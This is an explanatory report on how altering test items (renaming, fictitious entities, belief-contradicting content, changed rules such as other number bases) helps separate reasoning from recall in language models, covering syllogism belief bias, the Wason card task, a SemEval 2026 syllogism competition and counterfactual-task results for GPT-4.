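# Removing Meaning from Test Items to Separate Reasoning from Recall in Language Models

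## What it means to remove meaning from a test item

Researchers remove meaning from test items to find out how a large language model arrives at its answers. They take a question that models answer well, keep its structure and change its content. They may swap familiar names for random strings, replace real people with invented ones, state premises that contradict common belief, or alter a rule that everyone takes for granted. Then they compare scores on the two versions. On the simplest reading, a model that works the answer out from the question should do about as well on both, while a model that relies on what it learned in training about the words, the facts or the question itself should do worse on the changed one. The item with its usual words, facts and rules is the *original version*, and the changed item is the *altered version*. The *score gap* is the score on original versions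 minus the score on altered ones.

A language model reads and writes text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. For example, "attack" may become the two tokens "att" and "ack". *SoK* (Hartmann, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of what such models memorize, describes the usual course of training. The model first learns to predict the next token in a document from the tokens before it, using a vast collection of web pages and books. Developers then train it on examples of requests with good responses, and after that on ratings of its own responses. The *prompt* is the text that a user gives the finished model. The model's *prior* is whatever it brings to a prompt from training, such as word associations, facts about the world or the usual rules of arithmetic.

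### One item in three wordings

Blocksworld is a classic exercise in automated planning, the branch of AI that computes sequences of actions. A hand moves blocks one at a time. If the hand is empty, it can pick up a block from the table or unstack one from another block, as long as nothing is on top of the block it takes. It can then put that block down on the table or stack it on another block that has nothing on top. Suppose block c is on block a, block b is alone on the table, and the goal is to have a on b.

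Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, gave models problems of this sort in plain English, with misleading English words for the usual terms, and with random strings for them. This is the three-block item in those vocabularies, with each random string cut from sixteen characters to four:

| | Original wording | Random strings | Misleading words |
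|---|---|---|---|
| Start | c is on a; a and b are on the table; b and c are clear; the hand is empty | c 4dmf a; 51nb a, 51nb b; aqcj b, aqcj c; 3cov | c craves a; planet a, planet b; province b, province c; harmony |
| Goal | a is on b | a 4dmf b | a craves b |
| Step 1 | unstack c from a | xptx c from a | feast c from a |
| Step 2 | put down c | 9big c | succumb c |
| Step 3 | pick up a | 1jpk a | attack a |
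| Step 4 | stack a on b | 2ijg a from b | overcome a from b |

The prompt states the rules in the same vocabulary. For example, to "attack" an object, "province" and "planet" must be true of it, and "harmony" must also be true. Afterwards, "pain" is true of the object and the other three are false. This is the ordinary rule for picking up a block. The block must be clear and on the table, and the hand must be empty. Afterwards, the hand holds the block. Following the rules gives the same four steps in every column. A solver that relies on the meanings of the words instead is helped by "unstack", not helped by "xptx", and hindered by "feast".

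### What a correct answer leaves open

A model that returns the four plain-English steps may have applied the rules and found that c has to move before a can. Alternatively, its training data may have included this arrangement with its solution, or the model may have reproduced the order in which the four verbs tend to appear in texts about stacking blocks. The answer looks the same in each case. Hartmann and colleagues give a similar example from factual questions. Training documents may state that A is a student of B and that B is a professor at university X. A model that answers X when asked where A studies may have combined the two statements, read the answer elsewhere, or made a plausible guess that happened to be true.

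Researchers use "memorization" to mean at least three different things, and changing a test item can rule out one without ruling out another. The narrowest is recall of the item itself, which requires *contamination*, meaning that the training data contains test items or close copies of them. *FictionalQA* (2025), a dataset of invented facts, comes with a strict test for word-for-word recall, which gives the model the first part of a training text and checks whether it reproduces the rest exactly. Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, define this kind of recall as retrieval that typically succeeds only when changes to the wording are small.

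A model can also answer from knowledge of the subject matter, without any contamination. In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) describe a puzzle in which the solver has to infer rules of Welsh from pairs of Welsh and English sentences. GPT-5 can already translate Welsh, so the puzzle is trivial for it even if the puzzle was not in its training data. Sometimes, though, a question is meant to test knowledge. Nwadike and colleagues cite a multiple-choice question that asks for the name of the fallacy of treating a lack of evidence as proof. Nobody can derive the term "appeal to ignorance" from the question. They classify this example as memorization, while Khouja and colleagues would presumably call it knowledge, which suggests how loosely the word "memorization" is used.

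A model may also have learned a procedure that works only under the usual conditions. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) raise this concern in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, where they write of "narrow, non-transferable procedures". A pupil drilled in column addition can add two numbers he has never seen together, which takes more than recalling an item, but he may still be lost when he has to carry at nine instead of ten. Practice on a type of task can have this effect even if no test items have leaked. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school mathematics problems of one style with a model that has seen 10,000. The first model may still have to reason to solve the next problem, while the second may need only something like muscle memory.

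One could ask the model to show its working in a *chain of thought*, a series of intermediate steps that it writes before its answer. These steps also help the model work out the answer. A model computes each token in a fixed number of internal layers, so a single token gets no extra computation when the problem is hard. Writing steps lets the model store a partial result and build on it, for as many steps as the problem needs. *Reasoning models* normally work this way. *Fluid Representations in Reasoning Models* (Kharlapenko, Stolfo and colleagues, 2026) describes them as models that developers train to write long chains of thought, often tens of thousands of tokens, using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs.

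Nwadike and colleagues want evaluators to grade these written steps instead of the answer alone, checking both whether the steps are valid and whether they are faithful, meaning that they reflect how the model reached its answer. Faithfulness is harder to judge. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, cites work by Stechly and colleagues in which even chains of thought that made no sense improved performance on certain tasks. A tidy derivation is therefore weak evidence that the model used it to reach the answer. Altering the item offers a different test, in which the experimenter removes one thing the model may be relying on and checks whether it still gives the right answer.

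### Four kinds of alteration

*Renaming* replaces the names in an item consistently, as in the Blocksworld table. It removes what the names would have suggested and spoils word-for-word recall, because the remembered solution contains the wrong words. A model can still use a familiar procedure, such as a Blocksworld routine, once it has worked out which string stands for which action. Recall can also survive, because a model may recognise the original problem from its structure, which is called *re-identification*. Kharlapenko and colleagues saw this in the reasoning model QwQ-32B. Given one set of random strings, the model identified the task as Blocksworld and translated the terms back in about 2,000 tokens of reasoning, compared with 15,000 to 20,000 for other sets of names.

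The choice of new names also matters. *Lomekwi* (2026), a test of how models discover tools, compared three pools of labels over 40 episodes each with Claude Opus. Pronounceable nonsense such as "mifkand" was harmful. In one episode, the model invented a fantasy game around the words, including a "rune-sphere" and a hint that the test had never given. Random strings were hard to handle reliably, and single letters worked best. *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) compared three ways of renaming the rules across 35 games. Random strings gave the highest scores, followed by generic placeholder terms and then dictionary words. The papers may differ on random strings because their tasks made different use of the labels, but both found that names that look like real words are the worst choice when the aim is to remove meaning rather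 than to mislead.

Using *fictitious entities* is a milder change, in which the words keep their ordinary sense but the particular people, places or figures are invented. If the student, the professor and the university in the example from Hartmann and colleagues are all fictitious, the model cannot have read where the student studies, so it cannot recall the original answer and has to combine the two statements in the prompt. It can still draw on what it has learned about professors and universities, and on any routine for questions of this type.

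With *content that contradicts belief*, the model's prior knowledge still applies but favours the wrong answer. *Language models show human-like content effects on reasoning tasks* (Lampinen, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022) used the opening "If puddles are bigger than seas, then" and offered two endings, "seas are smaller than puddles", which follows logically, and "seas are bigger than puddles", which anybody would believe. A model that relies on its knowledge here gets the answer wrong, whereas with nonsense nouns that knowledge would simply not help. Contradiction is therefore a sensitive test of whether a model relies on knowledge, but a poor guide to how well it would do with no relevant knowledge, because the score also reflects how well it resists the believable answer. A change in judgements caused by a problem's subject matter rather than its logical form is called a *content effect*,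 and *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) lists evidence of it in both people and models.

A *changed rule* keeps the words but changes the conditions under which the solver works. Wu and colleagues call the result a *counterfactual task*. They write a task as a function *f<sub>w</sub>* that turns an input *x* into an output *y* under a set of conditions *w*. For addition, *w* includes the number base. The sum 35 + 26 is 61 in base 10. In base 9, the units add up to eleven, which is one nine and two left over, so the solver writes 2, carries 1 and gets 62. This is the one alteration aimed directly at procedures that work only under the usual conditions, and it also makes a remembered answer useless. However, Wu and colleagues stress that base 9 is not new to people, only less common, and that training data may well contain it.

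Changing a rule changes how the correct answer is derived but, strictly speaking, removes no meaning. The digits still stand for quantities, and the plus sign still means addition. If the blocks are renamed, the old solution is still correct once it is translated word for word. But no translation of "61" yields the base-9 sum, so the solver has to redo the calculation. The two methods are still related because both keep the general procedure the same while preventing the solver from relying on habit.

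### What "same structure" requires

All of these controls assume that the two versions share a structure. For the blocks, this assumption can be made precise. Let *m* map every situation and every action in the original version to exactly one counterpart in the altered version. The mapping preserves structure if, whenever action *s* leads from situation *p* to situation *q*, action *m*(*s*) leads from *m*(*p*) to *m*(*q*), and the altered version permits no other actions. A plan *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ then solves the original exactly when *m*(*s*₁), *m*(*s*₂), …, *m*(*s*ₙ) solves the altered version, so both solutions have the same number of steps in the same order. Valmeekam and colleagues note that the versions are essentially identical for a conventional planning program. Drew McDermott had used such disguises in a 1998 planning competition to check that the programs did not depend on a particular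 domain.

The correspondence is looser when a rule changes. Each kind of step still has a counterpart (add the column, write the remainder, carry), but the steps give different results.

A rewrite can keep the underlying facts of a test item and still change the reasoning it requires. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (2026) rewrites family puzzles so that "A is the brother of B" becomes "A is the sister-in-law's husband of B". The family tree stays the same, but the solver has to resolve an additional link, which is ambiguous because a sister-in-law can also be a spouse's sister. Even a consistent one-to-one replacement can add a step. The same benchmark replaces numbers in a series with names of planets, so that 4 is always Mars. In Blocksworld the word "unstack" only labels an action, but the pattern in a number series depends on 4 being one more than 3, so the solver has to recover the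 numbers before looking for the pattern.

Two versions of a test item can correspond step for step and still differ in difficulty. Psychologists have retold the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, as stories about monsters holding globes. In one story the monsters pass globes to each other, and in another they change the sizes of the globes they hold, but the possible moves correspond exactly. Kotovsky and Kushmerick (1991) report in *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* that people took about twice as long to solve one monster story as the other, and up to sixteen times as long to solve the hardest version in a wider set as the easiest. They attribute the differences to memory load, because checking whether a size change is legal requires imagining the new size and then comparing it with another globe. Extra work that the test is not meant to measure is called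 an *auxiliary demand*, and a structure-preserving mapping does not exclude it.

### Reasoning and the use of content

Khouja and colleagues summarise a common definition of reasoning as the ability to apply abstract rules to reach new judgements, and this report uses it as a working definition. The definition leaves open whether a judgement still counts as reasoning if the content of the problem helped to produce it, and researchers disagree about this.

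Højer holds that language models are not genuine reasoners. He describes a model as a function *κ* that assigns to each text *x* a probability distribution over the next token, and asks how far that distribution moves when someone changes the text without changing its logic. If *T* is a set of such changes, the model is approximately invariant when the distance between *κ*(·|*x*) and *κ*(·|*t*(*x*)) stays below a small bound for every *t* in *T*. (For renaming, one has to translate the output before comparing, because "feast" should now appear where "unstack" did.) Training rewards predicting text and does not enforce this invariance, so on Højer's account any logical consistency reflects regularities in the data. His formal description does not by itself show that models aren't genuine reasoners, since a theorem prover with finite memory would fit it too. His argument depends on the point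 about training and on experiments in which models fail after irrelevant changes.

Lampinen and colleagues argue that taking sensitivity to content as proof that a model does not reason assumes that reasoning is pure manipulation of symbols without meaning. People fail that standard too, and abstract reasoning may be a matter of degree in both people and models. In *Reasoning as Pattern Matching*, Studdiford and Lupyan (2026) gave 142 people and 46 models everyday problems. In one, Chicago is north of Ali, Ali turns around, and the question is where Chicago is now. Turning around does not change the answer, but people did worse when a painting replaced a distant city. People answered 71% of all the problems correctly, and models tended to err on the same ones. When the researchers disturbed individual units inside models, the units that responded to specific content mattered most for how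 closely the models' answers resembled people's, which is a different measure from correctness. DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5.2 scored 90% and 87%, well above the human participants, but matched human answers less closely.

Højer would therefore take equal scores on the original and altered versions to show only that a model's outputs are stable. For Lampinen and colleagues, a model could score lower on the altered version and still be reasoning as people do.

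## Syllogisms and card problems with varied content

The claim that content influences people's logic rests largely on experiments with *syllogisms*. A syllogism is an argument whose two premises and conclusion relate three terms using words such as "all", "some" and "no". The argument is *valid* if the conclusion must be true whenever both premises are true. Validity depends only on the argument's form, so a psychologist can fill one form with different terms to make the conclusion believable, unbelievable or meaningless.

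### Belief bias in people

Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2026), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, give the four meaningful arguments in this table, and the nonsense words are also theirs:

| Form | Believable | Unbelievable | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid: all A are B; all C are A; so all C are B | All birds have feathers. Robins are birds. So robins have feathers. | All mammals walk. Whales are mammals. So whales walk. | All blargs are zimons. All glorps are blargs. So all glorps are zimons. |
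| Invalid: all A are B; all C are B; so all C are A | All flowers need water. Roses need water. So roses are flowers. | All insects need oxygen. Mice need oxygen. So mice are insects. | All blargs are zimons. All glorps are zimons. So all glorps are blargs. |

The argument about roses is invalid, because flowers and roses could both need water without roses being flowers. It looks valid because its premises and conclusion are all true. The argument about mice proves that the form is invalid, since its premises are true and its conclusion is false. With blargs and glorps, readers have no beliefs about the content and have to find such a counterexample themselves.

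Evans, Barston and Pollard measured the influence of belief in *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning* (1983). Across three experiments, people accepted 89% of valid arguments with believable conclusions and 56% of those with unbelievable ones. For invalid arguments, the rates were 71% and 10%, respectively. On average, validity raised acceptance by 32 percentage points and believability by 47.

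Psychologists call this *belief bias*. Believability mattered more for invalid arguments (61 points) than for valid ones (33 points). Evans and colleagues considered the possibility that people accept a believable conclusion with little scrutiny and examine the logic only when the conclusion looks wrong. Dube, Rotello and Heit disagreed, arguing in 2010 that a believable conclusion makes people more willing to answer "valid" without making them worse at telling valid arguments from invalid ones.

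### The card selection task

Peter Wason's selection task, described in *Reasoning About a Rule* (1968), concerns a single "if … then" rule. In a common version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The rule is that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other. Participants must decide which cards they need to turn over to find out whether the rule is true.

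The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. Turning over the 4 is pointless, because the rule allows either a vowel or a consonant behind it. Most people choose the A alone or the A and the 4, and typically fewer than one in ten choose correctly.

Griggs and Cox (1982), in *The Elusive Thematic-Materials Effect in Wason's Selection Task*, asked students in Florida to imagine they were police officers. The rule was that a person drinking beer must be over 19, and the cards read "drinking a beer", "drinking a Coke", "16 years of age" and "22 years of age". The officer has to check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old, which corresponds to turning over A and 7. Of 40 students, 29 got this right, but none solved the abstract version.

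Griggs and Cox concluded that the drinking rule helped the Florida students because it reminded them of cases they knew, including people who had broken the rule. Realistic content alone does not explain the improvement, since a rule about postage on sealed envelopes did not help these students, who had no experience of such a rule. The postage rule had helped British participants in an earlier study. On this account, the students' success depended partly on memory, so the question that altered versions raise about models, whether they reason or recall, also applies to people.

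The solver's task also differs between the two versions. In the abstract version, the solver finds out whether a rule is true, while in the drinking version the rule is in force and the solver looks for people who break it. The cards correspond one to one, but people may reason differently about obligations than about facts, so the difference between 0 and 29 correct answers cannot be attributed to the wording of the cards alone.

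### The same problems for language models

Lampinen and colleagues tested language models and people on three tasks: one-step inferences such as the one about puddles and seas, syllogisms, and Wason's card task. In the first two, the content agreed with common belief, contradicted it or consisted of nonsense words. The card task used realistic rules (for example, skydivers must have a parachute), arbitrary rules and nonsense rules. The study appeared as a preprint in 2022, with Dasgupta as first author, and in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024.

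The study tested models that are now old, including Chinchilla, PaLM 2 and GPT-3.5, but it set the pattern for later work. Models and people both did better when the content supported the correct answer, and the models tended to be less confident on problems that took people longer. But on the card task, people did much worse than the larger models and made different errors.

Newer models show the same bias when they have to answer at once. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* tested ten models on a set of 1,280 syllogisms, built from ten triples of terms such as labradors, dogs and canines. The set covers all 64 possible pairs of premise types, with a true and a false conclusion for each triple. The table sets the results for one model, Qwen2.5-32B, beside those for people in 1983:

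| Arguments accepted as valid | People | Model, direct answer | Model, chain of thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 89% | 100% | 99% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 56% | 61% | 93% |
| Invalid, believable | 71% | 33% | 13% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 10% | 2% | 0% |
| Average effect of believability | 47 points | 35 points | 10 points |

The people and the model judged different syllogisms under different instructions, so small differences between the columns mean little. But believability clearly had a large effect when the model answered directly, and a chain of thought removed most of it. For the newer Qwen3-14B, the effect was 21 points with direct answers and about 1 point with a chain of thought.

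In December 2025, Poddar and colleagues tested 14 models on 40 syllogisms, each in four versions. One version used ordinary words, another used nonsense words, and the other two reversed the order of the premises. Replacing the words made almost no difference for the best models. Gemini 2.5 Flash judged 99.6% of the arguments correctly and gave the same answer to the ordinary and nonsense versions 99.2% of the time. Six models scored above 95%, and five scored below 70%.

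The paper also reports an average belief bias of 10.8 points, which is much harder to interpret. Poddar and colleagues compared accuracy on arguments where logic and belief lead to the same answer with accuracy on arguments where they conflict. However, they counted all the nonsense arguments as unbelievable. As a result, by their counts, the first group contains 18 valid and 64 invalid arguments, and the second contains 58 valid and 20 invalid ones. A program that always answers "invalid" would score 78% on the first group and 26% on the second, an apparent belief bias of 52 points.

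This explains most of the largest bias in the study. Llama 3.2 3B showed a difference of 47 points, but it accepted only 16% of valid arguments and rejected about 98% of invalid ones. Those two rates would produce a difference of about 43 points even if content never affected its answers. Qwen3-Next 80B Thinking showed 28 points, slightly less than the 30 expected from its own rates. These models tended to call arguments invalid, which is a different failing from belief bias.

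A model can also look consistent because it favours one answer. Llama 3.2 3B gave the same answer to the ordinary and nonsense versions 92% of the time, about as often as DeepSeek V3.1, but it judged only 59% of the arguments correctly, compared with 96% for DeepSeek. Agreement between versions therefore means little unless the model is also accurate.

Plausibility can also affect how models read a sentence, not just how they reason from it. *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025) introduced CenterBench, a set of 9,720 questions about sentences with one clause inside another, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed". Each plausible sentence has an implausible version with the same grammar, where, for example, mailmen prescribe medicine and doctors deliver mail. Across six models, the gap between scores on the plausible and implausible versions widened as the nesting deepened,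 and the median gap reached 26.8 points. This is consistent with models relying more on what usually happens as the grammar becomes harder to follow. People's gaps did not widen as steadily. However, models did worse on the plausible sentences when asked what an action led to.

### A competition to remove the effect

SemEval, a series of language-processing competitions, devoted Task 11 of its 2026 edition to content effects. Teams built systems to judge whether syllogisms are valid, regardless of whether they are plausible. In one training example, the premises are that some canines are not fish and that no fish are mammals, and the conclusion is that every canine is a mammal. The conclusion is true but does not follow from the premises. The first of four subtasks used English syllogisms. The others added irrelevant premises, eleven more languages, or both.

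The score combines accuracy with a measure of the content effect:

score = accuracy / (1 + ln(1 + content effect))

Both quantities are in percentage points. With an accuracy of 95 and a content effect of 5, the denominator is 1 + ln 6, or about 2.79, and the score is 34. With the same accuracy and no content effect, it is 95. (Entering the effect as the proportion 0.05 would give 91, which does not match how the published scores were calculated.)

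To measure the content effect, the organisers divide the syllogisms into the same four groups as in the 1983 experiments. Kartáč, Onderková and colleagues (2026), in *UFAL-CUNI at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, write out the definition. If *A* is the accuracy on a group, with V and I for valid and invalid and B and U for believable and unbelievable, the content effect is

¼ ( |*A*<sub>VB</sub> − *A*<sub>VU</sub>| + |*A*<sub>IB</sub> − *A*<sub>IU</sub>| + |*A*<sub>VB</sub> − *A*<sub>IB</sub>| + |*A*<sub>VU</sub> − *A*<sub>IU</sub>| ).

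The first two differences compare believable with unbelievable arguments. The last two compare valid with invalid arguments, so they are affected by any general bias towards one answer. A system that always answers "invalid" has a content effect of 50 under this definition, even though content has no effect on its answers.

One real system came close to this. In *FregeLogic at SemEval 2026 Task 11*, Akinfaderin and Diallo (2026) had a language model extract the logical form of each argument and pass it to Z3, an automatic logic solver. Extraction errors usually turned valid arguments into invalid ones and rarely did the reverse, so the solver on its own accepted only about half of the valid arguments but rejected nearly 98% of the invalid ones. Its content effect was 26, even though believability changed its accuracy by about 2 points on average.

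The score is also very sensitive to chance. The English test set has only 191 syllogisms, about 48 in each group. Even if an unbiased system has the same underlying accuracy *a* on every group, its measured accuracy will vary between groups. The formula counts every difference as positive, so the differences cannot cancel out. Kartáč and colleagues calculate that with *N* syllogisms per group, the expected content effect for such a system is about 200√(*a*(1 − *a*)/(π*N*)). For a system that is right 98% of the time, this is 2.3 points, enough to push its score below 50. They compared the competition entries with simulated unbiased systems and found that only four entries had a content effect that chance could not easily explain.

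Results on the English subtask, which Muhamad, Lopo and colleagues (2026), in *ITLC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, report, show what this does to a ranking:

| System | Accuracy | Content effect | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muhamad and colleagues, full system | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 12th place | 97.91 | 0.02 | 95.81 |
| 13th place | 99.48 | 1.06 | 57.68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash alone | 98.43 | 2.13 | 45.74 |

The system in 12th place got four of 191 answers wrong (97.91% accuracy), and the system below it got one wrong (99.48%). The 12th-place system still scored 38 points more because its mistakes were spread evenly over the four groups, while a single mistake has to fall in one group.

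At least nine entries had perfect scores in this subtask, but this does not mean that a language model reasoned without regard to content. Muhamad and colleagues used Gemini 3 Flash only to rewrite each argument in a standard form, such as "All B are A. All C are A. All C are B." A conventional program then looked up the form in a list of the 24 valid ones. Fu, He and colleagues (2026), in *YNJTC at SemEval-2026 Task 11*, also got a perfect score using a table of valid forms. Belief could still influence the rewriting, but not the lookup.

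Other teams trained the model itself. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on syllogisms that had abstract placeholders in place of real things. It reached an accuracy of 96.34% with a content effect of 2.15, no more than chance would produce at that accuracy. The system in *HABIB_TAZ at SemEval-2026 Task 11* (2026) used synthetic training data, and its team got perfect scores in two of the harder subtasks.

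Gemini 3 Flash on its own was also close to perfect, and its content effect of 2.13 is about what an unbiased system would show, but Muhamad and colleagues attribute some of its errors to plausibility. In their main example, no bikes are cars and every bike is a vehicle, so some vehicles are bikes. The organisers labelled this invalid and Gemini accepted it. But the competition follows Aristotle in assuming that every category has members, so the conclusion follows from the second premise. Kartáč and colleagues found an almost identical argument about birds and point out that the label reflects the strict definition of a syllogism, which this argument doesn't meet because "bikes" appears in both premises and in the conclusion. Gemini's answer was logically sound, so it is poor evidence of belief bias.

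Small models still have difficulty. When Kartáč and colleagues asked Qwen3 4B directly about 500 syllogisms, its accuracy was 84% and its content effect was 14.7, far above the 4 points or so that chance would explain. When a logic program made the final judgement, accuracy rose to 96% and the content effect fell to 2.3. Step-by-step reasoning does not always reduce the content effect. Akinfaderin and Diallo found that adding reasoning steps to the worked examples in Llama 4 Maverick's prompt raised its content effect from 3.8 to 10.1. On the 200 syllogisms they used, chance alone could account for 5 or 6 points, so the increase may be smaller than it looks.

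### Validity and truth inside the model

Scores show that believability affects a model's judgements, but they don't show how. *How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* examines models' *activations*, the lists of numbers that a model's internal layers compute as it processes a text. The models judged whether syllogisms were valid and, in a separate task, whether single statements such as "Some dogs are cats" were true.

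For each layer, the researchers took the activations just before the model gave its answer. They averaged these over all the syllogisms that the model called valid, and subtracted the average over those it called invalid:

*v*<sub>validity</sub> = *μ*<sub>valid</sub> − *μ*<sub>invalid</sub>

The resulting direction runs from arguments the model judges "invalid" to those it judges "valid", whether or not it judges them correctly. The researchers found a direction for plausibility in the same way, using statements that the model called true and false.

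In Qwen2.5-32B and Qwen3-14B, the two directions had a cosine similarity between 0.48 and 0.64, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. This similarity might arise only because both tasks call for one of two answers or share vocabulary. The researchers therefore repeated the procedure for two other judgements, whether a request is harmless and whether one term is more general than another. Neither of the resulting directions had a cosine similarity above 0.13 with the validity direction.

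The researchers then added the plausibility direction to the model's activations when it was about to answer "invalid", and subtracted it when it was about to answer "valid". In some late layers, this reversed a large share of the validity judgements. Intervening with the validity direction likewise reversed judgements about truth. Across models and prompts, greater similarity between the two directions correlated with a larger content effect.

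The researchers then tried to remove the bias by subtracting the average activations in the truth task from those in the validity task, multiplying the difference by 1.5 and adding it to the model's activations while it judged syllogisms. In Qwen2.5-32B, the effect of believability fell from 35 points to 7, and accuracy rose slightly, from 81.6% to 82.2%. Behavioural tests alone could not have shown that one adjustment to the activations can separate judgements of validity from judgements of truth this much.

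The evidence has two weaknesses. First, "valid" and "true" both express approval, while "harmless" and "more general" do not obviously do so. The shared direction may therefore represent approval in general, in which case the title's suggestion that the models confuse two logical concepts would be wrong. Second, adding a direction can reverse an answer, but plausibility may normally influence the model by another route.

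Chain of thought greatly reduced the content effect, but the two directions remained about as similar as before, so their similarity alone is not enough to produce the bias. Perhaps the written steps determine the answer before the shared direction can affect it, but the study only examined activations at the point of the final judgement.

### Whether it matters that people do it too

Lampinen and colleagues use the human results to defend models against the charge that a content effect shows they aren't reasoning. This limited defence works, because the participants in the 1983 study accepted 71% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions, and hardly anyone would say they were unable to reason. The defence requires only that someone can make the error and still be reasoning, not that people and models make it for the same reason.

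The error may still be harmful. Someone who asks a model whether a conclusion follows is most likely to need help when a bad argument has a believable conclusion. A model with the same bias as people will tend to approve the arguments that its user has already wrongly accepted. A model that made as many mistakes as people, but different ones, would be more useful for this purpose.

Some evidence supports the stronger claim that models and people make the error for the same reason. Evans and Curtis-Holmes found in 2005 that belief bias grows when people have to answer quickly, much as it does in models that answer without a chain of thought. Psychologists often explain the human effect by distinguishing fast, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking, and a chain of thought may seem like the slow kind.

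But people and models can show the same pattern of errors for different reasons, and their patterns also differ. Believability affected people mainly when the argument was invalid, which fits the idea that they accept believable conclusions without checking the logic. For Qwen2.5-32B, the effect was somewhat larger when the argument was valid (39 points, against 31 when it was invalid). People and models also differed in the card task and in CenterBench. Models don't seem to become more like people as they improve. The best models in the test by Poddar and colleagues were almost free of belief bias, and Studdiford and Lupyan found that two of the most accurate models matched human answers less closely.

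*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* suggests a cause specific to how models learn. Most valid arguments in ordinary texts have true premises, and therefore true conclusions, so a model that learns from these texts rarely needs to separate validity from truth. The study did not test this explanation. One test would be to train otherwise identical models on texts with different proportions of valid arguments from false premises and compare their content effects.

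## Familiar tasks under changed rules

Experiments with syllogisms keep the rules of logic fixed and vary the content. In 2023, Wu and colleagues mostly did the reverse. They changed a rule or condition in each of eleven tasks, from addition to chess, and compared models' scores on the original and changed versions.

### Two worlds and a comprehension check

Wu and colleagues call the conditions *w* in their notation *f<sub>w</sub>* a *world*. The default world, *w*<sup>default</sup>, contains the conditions that most texts take for granted, and a counterfactual world, *w*<sup>cf</sup>, changes at least one of them. The prompt has one part that states the task *f* and the input *x*, and another that describes the world *w*. The model's answer is

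*h*(*f*, *w*, *x*) = argmax<sub>*y*′</sub> *P*(*y*′ | prompt<sub>*f*</sub>(*f*, *x*), prompt<sub>*w*</sub>(*w*)),

which is the output *y*′ with the highest probability given both parts. It is correct if it equals *f<sub>w</sub>*(*x*). If the task is equally hard in both worlds, a lower score in the counterfactual world suggests that the model's method is tied to the default one.

For example, 27 + 62 is 100 in base 9, because the units add up to nine, and so do the digits in the next column plus the carried 1. A model that mistakenly adds in base 10 outputs 89, which is not a valid base 9 number because base 9 has no digit 9.

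A model might also fail because it misread or ignored the description of the changed world. Wu and colleagues therefore added a *comprehension check*, a much simpler task *g<sub>w</sub>* that can distinguish the two worlds. For arithmetic, they asked which number comes next. In base 9, 18 is followed by 20, so a model that answers 19 is not following the rule. Half of the 200 numbers ended in 0, to catch models that carry when they should not.

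### The eleven tasks

Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2. The table gives rounded percentages for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. The prompt asked the model to think step by step, except when the task was to write a program. A range covers several altered versions of a task.

| Task | What changes | Original | Altered | Comprehension check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add two-digit numbers | Base 8, 9, 11 or 16 | 98 | 39–74 | 90–100 |
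| Predict a program's output | Indexing starts at 1 | 74 | 25 | 91 |
| Write a program | Indexing starts at 1 | 83 | 41 | as above |
| Find a sentence's main subject and verb | Word order | 76 | 66–70 | 95–100 |
| Judge whether a conclusion follows | Premises contradict common sense | 99 | 83 | 97 |
| Give coordinates of objects in a room | Compass directions swapped, rotated or shuffled | 98 | 9–71 | 100 |
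| Write code that draws an object | Object upside down or rotated | 86 | 47–52 | 87–99 |
| Finger guitar chords | One or two strings retuned | 43 | 10–26 | 100 |
| Name a note in a famous melody | Key | 64 | 45 | 94 |
| Judge whether a chess opening is legal | Knights and bishops trade places | 88 | 54 | 100 |
| Complete a set in the card game SET | Rule for the number on the cards | 100 | 61 | 96 |

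GPT-4 could often state a rule that it failed to apply. It always gave the correct starting positions for the knights and bishops, but it scored 54% on the altered chess openings, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When Wu and colleagues rotated the compass by 180 degrees, GPT-4 gave the new directions correctly every time but placed all three objects correctly in only 9% of rooms. Random placement would be correct in about 17%, so the usual directions were probably still influencing its answers.

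### Addition in other bases

These are GPT-4's scores for two-digit addition, again in rounded percentages:

| | Base 8 | Base 9 | Base 10 | Base 11 | Base 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 82 | 23 | 100 | 38 | 63 |
| Step by step | 60 | 39 | 98 | 57 | 74 |
| Step by step, 1 worked example | 97 | 48 | 100 | 26 | 49 |
| Step by step, 16 worked examples | 100 | 88 | 100 | 87 | 89 |
| Comprehension check | 98 | 90 | 100 | 91 | 100 |

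Misunderstanding the base cannot explain most of the drop. GPT-4 passed 90% of the checks of whether it understood base 9. If it had handled each of the two columns correctly at that rate, it would have got about 81% of the sums right, but it got only 39%.

GPT-4 generally did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10. Wu and colleagues interpret this as a memorization-like effect, because performance follows how often a rule appears in texts. The pattern is clearest when the model answers directly. With step-by-step answers, its score in base 8 was only 4 points higher than in base 11, and with 16 worked examples, it did no better in base 16 than in the rare bases.

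The worked examples closed the gap in base 8 and narrowed it in the others. Wu and colleagues emphasise what remained, since the improvement was levelling off by the sixteenth example. But in base 9 the examples cut the gap from 60 points to about 12. GPT-4 could therefore carry out most of these additions once it had seen the procedure written out, and its first score understated what it could do. (A single example made matters worse in bases 11 and 16, perhaps because these bases use letters as digits.)

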